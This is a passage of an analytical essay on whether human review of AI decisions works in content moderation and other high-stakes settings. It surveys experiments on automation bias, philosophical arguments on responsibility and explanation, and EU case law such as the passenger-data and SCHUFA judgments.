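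Explanations can also change what people do without changing how much they say they trust the system. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) asked 1,473 Americans which news items they would share. Warning labels made them better at telling true from false items when deciding what to share, and labels with explanations seemed to work slightly better. But the explanations didn't raise people's reported trust in the labels. A platform that surveys its reviewers about trust therefore learns little about whether they decide well.

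### Helping users report illegal content

Under the DSA, users can report illegal content to a platform and must explain why they think it is illegal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could help users do this. Each of the 450 participants, all in Germany, saw a feed of 12 invented posts. Two were illegal under German law, for example because they incited hatred or offered drugs for sale. Participants had to find these, choose the legal provision that applied and write down their reasons.

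A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short justification, which is how most explanation tools work. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both AI groups, the advice was right for one of the illegal posts and wrong for the other. When it was wrong, the people who saw several provisions got stronger arguments for the wrong provision.

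| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments for and against made people much better at resisting the AI's bad advice. They helped most when the AI's answer was wrong but legally close to the right one, which was also the kind of error that misled people most. When the AI was right, the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

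Based on these figures, if users kept behaving the same way, an AI that was right more than about 80 percent of the time would do better alone than with a user under either design. In the experiment, the AI was right only half the time, so users had unusually many mistakes to correct.

Choosing the right provision didn't lead people to write better reasons. Two trained assessors rated the written reasons, and neither AI group did reliably better than the group without AI. When the AI had suggested an overly broad provision, people who saw arguments for and against were also no less likely to demand a severe penalty than those who saw one suggestion. In the first group, 92 percent did so, compared with 82 percent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

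The participants were ordinary users who spent more than three minutes on a report, far longer than moderators usually get. A platform that wanted this benefit would have to reserve the design for difficult cases and allow more time for them.

### Whether human oversight prevents discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested whether human decision-makers would prevent an AI system from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

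The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game in which they decided how much money to return to a lender. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, among other things, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from about 91 to 85 percent.

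Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend money to. Some worked without AI, some with the generic AI and some with the fair AI. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had done. Those with AI could see how much each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade, and the researchers told them whether relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

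The warning didn't make the professionals more cautious. They followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women instead. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

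Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, because people would have earned more by following the AI much more often. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Yet they still reproduced the AI's bias, because this weak influence was enough to turn a preference for women into one for men.

The professionals' own preferences also affected whom they chose, and the effect was equal whether they used either AI or no AI. In interviews, some said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

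The JRC used a much simpler model than today's language models, and hiring differs from moderation. But moderators are in a similar position, because someone who judges one post at a time can't tell if the system flags posts in a certain dialect twice as often as others. The JRC's results suggest that telling them about it may not be enough. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for going beyond human checks of AI suggestions.

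### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests they often can't. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong it can blame that person instead of the algorithm or the people who chose it.

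Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies to platforms. When Google reported Mark over the photos for his son's doctor, its human check made the accusation look better founded than a classifier's score alone would have.

The experiments support Green's first point, within limits. They show that people often fail to correct AI, but that people who are better than the AI at a task can improve its decisions considerably. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes British child welfare workers who corrected bad algorithmic advice. None of the experiments tested whether oversight rules make people accept systems they would otherwise have rejected, which is a political question.

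Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then decide whether to approve the algorithm. For a platform, this would mean testing the reviewers and the model together before launch. If they did no better together than the model alone, the platform could not present the reviewers as a safeguard against the model's mistakes.

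### What makes reviewers more effective

One remedy is to have reviewers judge a post before they see its score. They can't simply adopt the model's answer, and the platform learns when reviewers and the model disagree. Sekwenz and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people relied less on bad AI advice if the interface made them think before accepting it. Green also discusses having people decide first, but relies on other researchers' experiments. None of the moderation experiments described here compared reviewers who decided first with reviewers who saw the score immediately. Deciding first could also make reviewers cling to their initial answer, which would do more harm than good if the model is usually right.

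Giving reviewers more time should also help, though the evidence for this is limited. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites research showing that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement, and may lead them to focus on some kinds of harmful content and become less sensitive to others. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, people who took longer accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones. The researchers didn't assign people different amounts of time, so the slower participants may just have been more careful.

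Platforms can also mix in test posts on which specialists have already agreed. Suppose a reviewer gets 30 of these per shift, half of them with a deliberately wrong suggestion. After about 13 shifts, the reviewer will have seen 200 wrong suggestions. If the reviewer has accepted 60 of them, the undercorrection rate is 30 percent, give or take 6 points. The other test posts show how often the reviewer rejects good advice.

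Such tests measure a reviewer's performance, but there is little evidence that they improve it. Test posts could provide the feedback that the JRC's participants asked for. However, in an experiment described in the Parliament Magazine article, people did not learn to disregard a bad algorithm, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. A platform may therefore have to act on the results itself, for example by sending posts in a certain dialect only to reviewers who have shown that they judge such posts well.

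Reviewers also need the power to overrule the model, and overruling it should take no more effort than agreeing. Many systems require a written reason only from people who reject a suggestion. In the emissions experiment, having to type in just one number made people reject fewer suggestions. A platform that needs written reasons could ask for them on a random sample of decisions, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the model.

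The JRC's participants were free to overrule the AI and often did, partly to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend clear guidelines on when to overrule it and regular checks of the final decisions for bias. If reviewers reverse 30 percent of wrong flags on posts about Christians but only 10 percent of those on posts about Muslims, their corrections make the system more accurate but less fair.

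## Arguments for and against leaving the final decision to a human

When a model is more accurate than the available reviewers, giving them the final decision usually adds mistakes. But accuracy is not the only reason to have a person decide. Some arguments for a human decision depend on people correcting errors, while others are based on responsibility, reasons or respect and would apply even if the model seldom made mistakes.

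### Context and judgement

Whether a post breaks a rule often depends on facts that aren't in the post or the rule. People can look for those facts and notice when a rule doesn't fit the case, while a model applies patterns from its training data. According to this argument, a person should make the final decision whenever context matters.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how US and European law places people in automated decisions, gives a medical example. Software that estimates a treatment's risk may assume that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate.

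The Pakistani parliament speech case supports leaving the final decision to a human, because specialists recognised a figure of speech that Meta's systems had flagged. The case of the photos Mark took for his son's doctor doesn't support this, because Google's human reviewer knew no more than the classifier did about the nurse's request for them. Whoever decides needs that information, and a model that could read the user's explanation might be able to use it too.

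A platform that wants people to judge only the hard cases needs a model to find them, because there are too many posts for people to sort. Dietrich objects that irony and coded language confuse a model both when it classifies posts and when it decides which ones need human review. If it confidently mistakes an ironic remark for hate speech, it will delete the post without sending it to a reviewer.

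### Errors that repeat at scale

A model that misclassifies a phrase repeats the mistake wherever the phrase appears. Suppose 50,000 posts a day contain a harmless religious greeting, and a model classifies it as a threat and removes them all. If 100 reviewers shared these posts equally and ten of them made the same mistake, those ten would remove only 5,000. The model may still be more accurate on average, because it classifies most other phrases correctly, but its mistakes all affect the same group. Human review should prevent this as long as reviewers don't all make the same mistakes.

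Crootof and colleagues describe a case from Michigan, where a state agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. The system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many people never checked, charged people with fraud and, if they didn't reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No person was involved in these cases. An audit later found that 93 percent of these automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed.

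Human review was associated with far fewer errors, but a process that wrongly accuses 44 percent of people is still unusable. The agency needed someone who could see the overall error rate and stop the system. The greeting needs the same kind of oversight. A reviewer who judges one post at a time can't see that the system has flagged the phrase 50,000 times, but an engineer who monitors the totals can see this and restore all the posts with a single correction.

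### Someone has to answer for the decision

The philosophical debate about responsibility for learning machines goes back to Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has three steps:

- People are responsible for what a machine does only if they are able to predict its behaviour.
- The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its future behaviour.
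- They are therefore not responsible for it, and neither is anyone else.

Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, so society faces a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas can't close. Having a person approve each decision seems to close it, because that person has chosen the outcome.

The first premise is too strong for content moderation. A platform can't predict which posts it will remove by mistake, but it can estimate how many by rechecking a sample. Managers who know this number and keep the system running have accepted those mistakes. They have also chosen the consequences of a flag, such as a warning or the loss of an account. They can answer for these choices even if nobody can explain an individual score. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) likewise treat responsibility for learning machines as something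 people must assign through policies that account for how little they can predict.

The reviewer is often the wrong person to hold responsible. According to Crootof and colleagues, someone who makes the final decision can fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. A moderator with only seconds per item lacks at least the time.

The researcher M.C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who built or bought it.

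Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station was steering was so small that neither helmsman saw the mistake. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

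*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns lawmakers against making that person a scapegoat. If a reviewer approves a wrong child abuse flag after a few seconds, the company can blame human error even though it set the time limit and withheld the context. The need for someone to be responsible is a better reason to name a manager who answers for the system's thresholds than to add a reviewer who approves the flags.

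### Reasons that a user can contest

Vredenburgh (2021) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a right to explanations of what caused a decision about them and of the rules that are supposed to justify it. The right protects an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which is being able to present one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adjust one's behaviour to the rules. In her view, this matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't easily avoid. She holds that opaque decisions seriously threaten this interest, that explanations are necessary to protect it, and that the burden of providing them is tolerable.

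Instagram users who lost their accounts over accusations of child sexual exploitation, without learning which post had broken the rules, illustrate her point. They could deny the accusation but could not address the post behind it. Although joining Instagram is voluntary, a business may depend on its account, and nobody can opt out of a police investigation. Dietrich adds that the largest networks have become a "quasi-public forum", so that leaving one means giving up a share in public debate.

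However, users can have a right to reasons without having a right to a human decision. A platform could tell the user which post and which rule led to the ban, and which change to the post would have kept its score below the threshold. A reviewer who only presses "approve" provides none of this information. Crootof and colleagues point out that someone whose job is to justify a decision needs to understand how the machine reached it, but does not need the power to change it. Without that understanding, the person can only invent a plausible reason afterwards.

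People may still find such a reason convincing. In a 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite, people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. A platform could therefore make a decision look fairer by having a person announce it. But in the study, the source of the data affected people's views far more than who made the decision.

*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, even when a bureaucracy makes a specific decision about them. In moderation, the risk of giving an explanation also depends on who receives it. Explaining a ban to a parent carries little risk, but a scammer can use the explanation to avoid the next flag.

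Users could also contest decisions without a person judging each case. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) propose building disagreement into moderation systems, as in courts, where opposing sides argue and different bodies hold different powers. They would separate the system's functions and set "contesting algorithms" against it. For example, a second model with different training could search for reasons to keep a post that the first marked for removal. This might expose more mistakes than a hurried reviewer would, but the user would still need to know the outcome and the reasons for it.

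### Respect for the person affected

The dignity argument holds that treating people as objects wrongs them, and that a machine that makes a serious decision about people reduces them to their data. People are therefore entitled to have a fellow human decide, whether or not that human corrects any mistakes. Crootof and colleagues find this concern about dignity in legal scholar Lee Bygrave's account of European law, which warns that a person's "data shadow" may come to count for more than the person. Another legal scholar, Tal Zarsky, calls the strong form of the argument "neo-Luddite".

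The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a related argument, that judges and the people they judge should be able to change places. A review of their work in the online law journal Jotwell connects this with democracy, where anyone who dispenses justice must also be subject to the law. An AI can't stand trial under the rules it applies. But a moderator in Manila who decides whether a post is illegal in Germany isn't normally subject to German law either, so human review as platforms now organise it would often not meet this requirement.

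The weaker form of the dignity argument values human reviewers for what they do, such as listening to the user's side. Most human review bears little resemblance to this. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman doubt that having a badly paid worker on the other side of the world glance at a post serves anyone's dignity.

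The argument is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Few people would feel degraded if a machine alone hid their duplicate comment, but someone a platform accuses of child abuse has a much better claim to speak to a person.

Moderators have dignity too, and reviewing disturbing material can harm them. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek suggests in an interview for *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022) that platforms might accept some mistakes to spare them, and names child sexual abuse material as a possible case. This makes sense for blocking copies of known images, where mistakes are rare. But a false accusation of child abuse does so much damage that platforms should be reluctant to close an account or alert the authorities over a new image without human review. Platforms could reduce the harm to moderators by having them review only these cases.

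### The double-standard objection

Human decisions are also opaque. Crootof and colleagues cite a study of juvenile court judges, who on average gave harsher sentences in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. None of these judges would have listed the loss among their reasons. Psychologists have also found that people often don't know why they made a choice.

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. We accept a person's decision if they can give ordinary reasons for it, without asking what happened in their brain. If people are no more transparent than algorithms, we shouldn't demand a deeper explanation from algorithms.

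Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that some situations do justify a higher standard for algorithms. There are two reasons to agree with them about moderation. First, when a reviewer says "I removed it because it was a threat", we can usually assume that they understood a threat roughly as we do, but a model that outputs the same reason may have reacted to the author's dialect. Second, a flawed model can affect millions of posts a day, compared with hundreds for a misguided reviewer.

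A model is also easier to test than a human reviewer. Engineers can run it on many versions of the same post, whereas a reviewer would remember the earlier versions. But people can answer questions, and Crootof and colleagues note that societies have long-established ways of questioning them and finding faults in their reasoning. It would be reasonable to hold models and reviewers to the same standard of fairness but ask for different evidence, such as test results from the model and answers from the reviewer.

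### When accuracy matters more than explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should sometimes prefer an accurate black box to a less accurate system they understand. Doctors have long used effective treatments before anyone knew why they worked. When knowledge of causes is incomplete, test results showing that a method works can matter more than an explanation of how it works. Applied to moderation, this argument would favour an opaque model if it made fewer mistakes than both an interpretable model and a human reviewer.

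The comparison with medicine works best for fraud. If a payment turns out to have used a stolen card, the platform learns that its flag was right, much as a doctor learns that a patient has recovered. Hate speech has no such independent check, so a model's accuracy is measured by its agreement with people who interpret the rule. Those people may disagree with one another or apply a bad rule. For lawful borderline content, the rule itself is also vague.

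London's argument also concerns the choice between systems. It doesn't help the few users whom the better system gets wrong. They need to know the reason for the decision, regardless of whether the system is 90 or 99 percent accurate.

### What the human is there to do

These arguments call for different people doing different jobs. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop can have, and recommend that lawmakers state which ones they want. Applied to moderation, the roles might look like this:

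| Role | What the person does | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Reverses wrong flags | Better judgement than the model on those posts, and power to overrule it |
| Resilience | Stops a system that malfunctions | Current error figures and an off switch |
| Justificatory | Explains a removal to the user | Insight into what drove the score |
| Dignitary | Hears a user who may lose an account | Time, and a way to talk with the user |
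| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | Authority over thresholds and penalties |
| Stand-in | Shows that the platform has done something about automation | Only to be present |
| Friction | Slows the system down | A step that the system can't skip |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | Only to be employed |
| Interface | Helps users deal with the system | Knowledge of the rules and the appeals process |

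One person can have several roles, but they can conflict. A delay before a ban takes effect gives an innocent user time to respond, but the same delay would have been disastrous during the Christchurch attack, when people were uploading hundreds of thousands of copies of the video.

People may also claim that human reviewers serve one role when they actually serve another. Crootof and colleagues note that professionals who want to keep their jobs often say that the system needs them to catch errors. If the aim is to catch errors, a better model might do that more cheaply. A platform can likewise announce that "humans review our decisions" when those humans are only stand-ins.

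A law that requires careful review whenever a person is involved may encourage platforms to leave people out. YouTube reportedly automates copyright removals partly because people would expect a human decision to include a proper analysis of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying.

Crootof and colleagues criticise lawmakers who simply assign each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. Combining people and machines creates a new system with its own failures. They recommend regulating the whole system, as regulators do with nuclear reactors, instead of only the person in it.

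### Overseeing the system instead of single posts

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that lawmakers tend to picture moderation as a court system, in which moderators apply rules to one post at a time and users appeal to a higher level. Douek thinks this leads lawmakers to demand more and more individual rights, which produce "accountability theatre".

She argues that regulators should oversee how platforms design and run their systems, for three main reasons. First, mistakes are unavoidable at this scale, so the useful question, as she put it in an earlier article, *Governing Online Speech* (2021), is which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. Second, the most important choices, such as how widely to spread posts or when to lower a threshold, come before any individual decision. Third, appeals correct only the mistakes that someone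 contests.

In the interview with Hendrix, Douek supports the last premise with figures from Meta's Oversight Board. For every appeal from someone who wanted another person's post removed, the Board received 20 from people whose own content Meta had taken down. People care more about their own posts, so this ratio doesn't mean that Meta makes 20 times as many mistakes when it removes posts as when it leaves them up. A system that learns mainly from appeals will therefore give too little weight to harmful posts that were left up.

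Reviewers can also miss harm when they judge posts one at a time. If 500 accounts each send someone a mildly rude message, a reviewer may find nothing wrong with any single message, even though together they amount to harassment.

Douek wants platforms to publish annual moderation plans, report on whether they followed them and submit to audits. She would also separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who lobby governments or work on growth. Separating the teams could prevent a lobbyist from protecting a politician's post, which an appeal might reveal only after it had happened.

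Griffin and Stallman apply this approach to users' complaints under the DSA. They argue that people must supervise the complaint system but need not review every complaint. Working from an earlier list of six roles for humans, they think human review should mainly improve the system and help users understand its decisions. They oppose preserving moderation jobs for their own sake, because the working conditions are so bad.

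In Griffin and Stallman's design, a smaller, better trained and better paid staff examines representative samples of decisions. The staff can see what triggers the flags and teach the system to distinguish, for example, news reports about terrorism from recruitment propaganda. Griffin and Stallman make an exception for users who lose their whole account. They argue that these users should be able to appeal to and communicate with a person, except in cases such as spam.

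The volume of removals supports this division of labour. Griffin and Stallman report that YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months. If users appealed against 1 percent of these removals, YouTube would have 11.6 million appeals to decide. About 130 full-time reviewers could handle them at 20 seconds each, but at ten minutes each YouTube would need about 4,000. A person could therefore look at every appeal, but reviewing them all carefully would be expensive. A platform gets more from the same staff if they spend their time on samples and lost accounts than if they glance at millions of comments.

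### What an individual loses

Under system-level oversight, a user whose post is wrongly removed may never get it back. Staff recheck only a small sample of removals, so they will probably never see the post. Their findings may improve the next version of the model, but that would help the author only with future posts.

Dietrich compares three ways of supervising the automated removal of hate speech: reviewing every decision, reviewing a selection, and having independent experts regularly examine the whole system. He considers only the last one feasible, and accepts it while admitting that it doesn't fully protect the individual's right to free expression. Complaints would mainly be used to find common errors.

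He defends it by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Only a ban on social networks could prevent every wrongful removal, and leaving up all hate speech would silence the people it targets. He also considers these mistakes less serious than traditional censorship, because they affect most users only occasionally and leave them free to post other things. Platforms can reduce the harm by demoting doubtful posts instead of removing them.

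This defence works better for single posts than for accounts. Someone who has lost an account can't post other things there, and someone Google has reported to the authorities has suffered more than an occasional inconvenience. The defence also assumes that mistakes are spread fairly randomly. Dietrich concedes that the more a system's errors follow a bias against certain groups or opinions, the closer it comes to traditional censorship. So people who write in a poorly understood dialect would have the strongest claim to individual review, but he notes that disadvantaged groups may be less likely to complain.

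In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply to Douek, Klonick (2023) rejects the choice between individual rights and oversight of the system. She agrees that single decisions often come too late to help users and do little to change the system, but argues that they are part of it, so understanding the system requires studying them too. She fears that Douek's approach could undo protections that took years to win. She also doubts that more reports would end the theatre, citing research in which factory workers who were watched more closely became better at hiding what they did.

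Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, similarly worries that adding rules and procedures may not make messy human behaviour predictable. A platform can perfect its audit reports just as it can perfect its form letters to users who appeal. Individual complaints at least come from outsiders who have no reason to make the company's figures look good.

### If models judge better than reviewers

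Suppose a platform has to decide whether to ban each of 10,000 accounts, and its model would misjudge 200 of them while its reviewers would misjudge 400. The argument from context then doesn't justify letting reviewers decide every case. It still justifies letting them decide any group of cases in which they are reliably better, for instance because only they can phone the user.

The strong form of the dignity argument still holds, but having people make all 10,000 decisions would lead to 200 more mistakes. Some of the users wrongly banned might well have preferred that the machine decide. The platform can reduce the number of extra mistakes by offering a human decision only to users who ask for one.

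More accurate models also weaken some reasons for giving explanations. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), writing about AI in courts, consider utilitarian, rights-based and relational grounds for a right to explanation. If explanations are useful mainly because they expose mistakes, they become less useful as mistakes become rarer. But the error rate makes no difference if platforms owe them to users out of respect. Greater accuracy doesn't weaken Vredenburgh's argument either, because a low average error rate doesn't help users defend themselves against a particular decision. Both arguments require platforms to give the real reasons for a decision, but neither requires a person to have made it.

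Someone still has to check whether the model remains better than the ordinary reviewers. The reviewers can no longer do this alone, because when they disagree with the model, they will usually be wrong. The platform needs specialists with more time and information, like those who examined the Pakistani speech. These specialists can judge only a small sample, which is another reason to concentrate human work on the system.

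Finally, a model can be more accurate only by a standard that people have set. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who govern others must use their power in a way that people can know about and challenge, according to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*. This applies to the rules as well as to individual removals. A model may apply Meta's rule against incitement very well, but its accuracy can't show whether that rule should make an exception for news reports.

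## EU law on opaque systems in high-risk decisions

EU law has no general ban on opaque systems in high-risk decisions, but it requires the organisations that use them to inform people, explain certain decisions and provide human oversight. For the screening of air passengers, however, the EU's highest court barred self-learning systems, partly because it might be impossible to find out why they flagged someone.

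"High-risk" is a legal category in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers a list of uses, such as assessing job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products. A high-stakes decision can fall outside this category, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may still apply, because its rule on automated decisions depends on how seriously a decision affects someone.

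*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists lack of transparency, bias and poor accuracy among the risks that the Act's requirements address. Companies therefore have to manage opacity, but they may still use opaque models. The Act does not include the rule Rudin discussed, which would ban black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.

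The Act's outright bans concern what people use AI for. Since February 2025, for example, nobody in the EU may use AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. This ban applies to a model with three readable rules as well as to a neural network.

### The passenger-data judgment

Under the EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data, such as itineraries and payment details, to a national unit that looks for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Software compares the data with police databases, much as platforms compare uploads with known images. It can also test passengers against preset criteria, such as a last-minute one-way ticket bought with cash. Like a classifier, this second check can flag people nobody has suspected before.

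A Belgian human rights organisation challenged Belgium's version of these rules, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), states must limit their powers to what is strictly necessary. They may not collect data on flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat.

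Because the directive calls the screening criteria "pre-determined", the Court concluded in paragraph 194 that the national units may not use self-learning systems. The Court described these as systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review" the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting, as quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case.

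Paragraph 195 adds that an opaque system may deprive people of their right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. If nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the official who reviews the flag can't check the reasons for it, and the passenger can't show a court that the program discriminated.

The Court also explained, in paragraphs 202 to 213, what has to happen after a flag:

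- A person at the national unit must review each match individually, by non-automated means, before passing it on.
- The unit must give its reviewers clear, objective criteria for checking whether the passenger may really be involved in serious crime and whether the automated processing discriminated.
- It must document the reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful.
- The police and other authorities may not act against someone on the automated result alone, and must give the human review priority where the two disagree.
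- The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage.
- If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. So must the passenger, except where state security is at risk.

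Review was necessary because, according to figures the judges had, at least five out of every six people flagged by the automated checks in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. The base-rate problem affects passenger screening as well as content moderation.

These requirements go well beyond having a person approve the result. Review by someone with a few seconds per case, no written criteria and no information about what caused the flag would not satisfy them.

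### How far the judgment reaches

It is unclear whether the judgment also bars a neural network that engineers have trained, tested and then frozen. Such a network doesn't change its own weights, but nobody may be able to explain its flags. Self-modification and opacity are separate properties, as these examples show:

| System | Changes its own criteria | Officials can tell why it flagged someone | Position under the judgment |
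|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by officials | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Short weighted list that resets its weights every night without approval | Yes | Yes | Barred |
| Deep network with frozen weights | No | Often not | Disputed |

Defenders of a frozen network can point to paragraph 194, where the Court excluded only machine learning systems that can change their assessment without human involvement. A frozen network's weights are set before any passenger books a flight, so in that sense they are pre-determined.

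However, the argument about opacity applies to a frozen network as much as to one that keeps learning. Reviewers have to check whether the criteria discriminate, and they can't read criteria that are spread over millions of weights. They could change a passenger's nationality in the data and see whether the flag disappears, but this would test for only one kind of discrimination at a time. The stricter interpretation seems better for passenger screening because the Court's requirements for human review and judicial remedies would otherwise be very hard to meet.

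The ban on self-learning systems does not automatically apply beyond passenger data, because it depends on the word "pre-determined" in one directive. The requirement for human review applies more widely. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about security services' automated analysis of phone and internet data, the Court had already required a person to re-examine each positive result before the authorities act against anyone.

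The argument about remedies applies most widely, because Article 47 of the Charter protects anyone whose rights under EU law a public authority may have violated. If the police use an opaque system to select people for investigation under EU rules, those people can argue that they need to know enough about the selection to challenge it. The EU's planned travel authorisation system, ETIAS, could raise the same issue, because its algorithm screens visa-free visitors for risk indicators.

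National courts do not have to conclude that opaque systems are forbidden. In 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on software that police in Hesse and Hamburg could use to analyse the data they held. The court recognised that self-learning systems can become hard to follow, but reasoned that this makes the intrusion more serious and calls for stronger safeguards.

The judgment doesn't directly govern private companies that score their users. Those companies must follow the GDPR, which has its own rule on automated decisions.

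### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and decisions to which the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as a person's religion or ethnic origin.

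Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions merely by having an employee approve every result. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it still harder to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind their credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions.

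If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument that only the lender made a decision, applicants would have had nobody to ask how their scores were calculated. The lender did not know, and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as the decision-maker. The Court instead ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, the score played a determining role because a low one led to a refusal almost every time. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so organisations must comply even if nobody objects.

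The ruling leaves open how strongly someone has to rely on a score. Suppose one bank refuses 98 percent of applicants with a low score, and another refuses 60 percent after examining their income and savings. The first bank's score probably plays a determining role, but the high refusal rate doesn't prove it, because loan officers who never saw the score might have refused most of the same people. To measure the score's influence, the bank would have to compare decisions made with and without it, as researchers do when they test whether human oversight works.

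SCHUFA makes the step that determines the outcome, rather than the last step, the focus for anyone designing a process with human review. A company can't avoid Article 22 by selling its scores to another company whose staff then follow them.

### What explanation people can demand

The GDPR entitles people affected by such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. A non-binding recital mentions an explanation of the decision, but Article 22 itself doesn't.

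In February 2025, the Court of Justice settled much of this dispute in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses creditworthiness (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that the customer could not afford it. The Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and the case was about what it had to disclose.

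The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. A company might satisfy the duty by telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

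That last suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation. Suppose an operator requires a score of 0.60 and a customer gets 0.54. The company could tell the customer that the score would have been 0.62 without two recent changes of address. The customer can check whether the addresses are right and object if they aren't.

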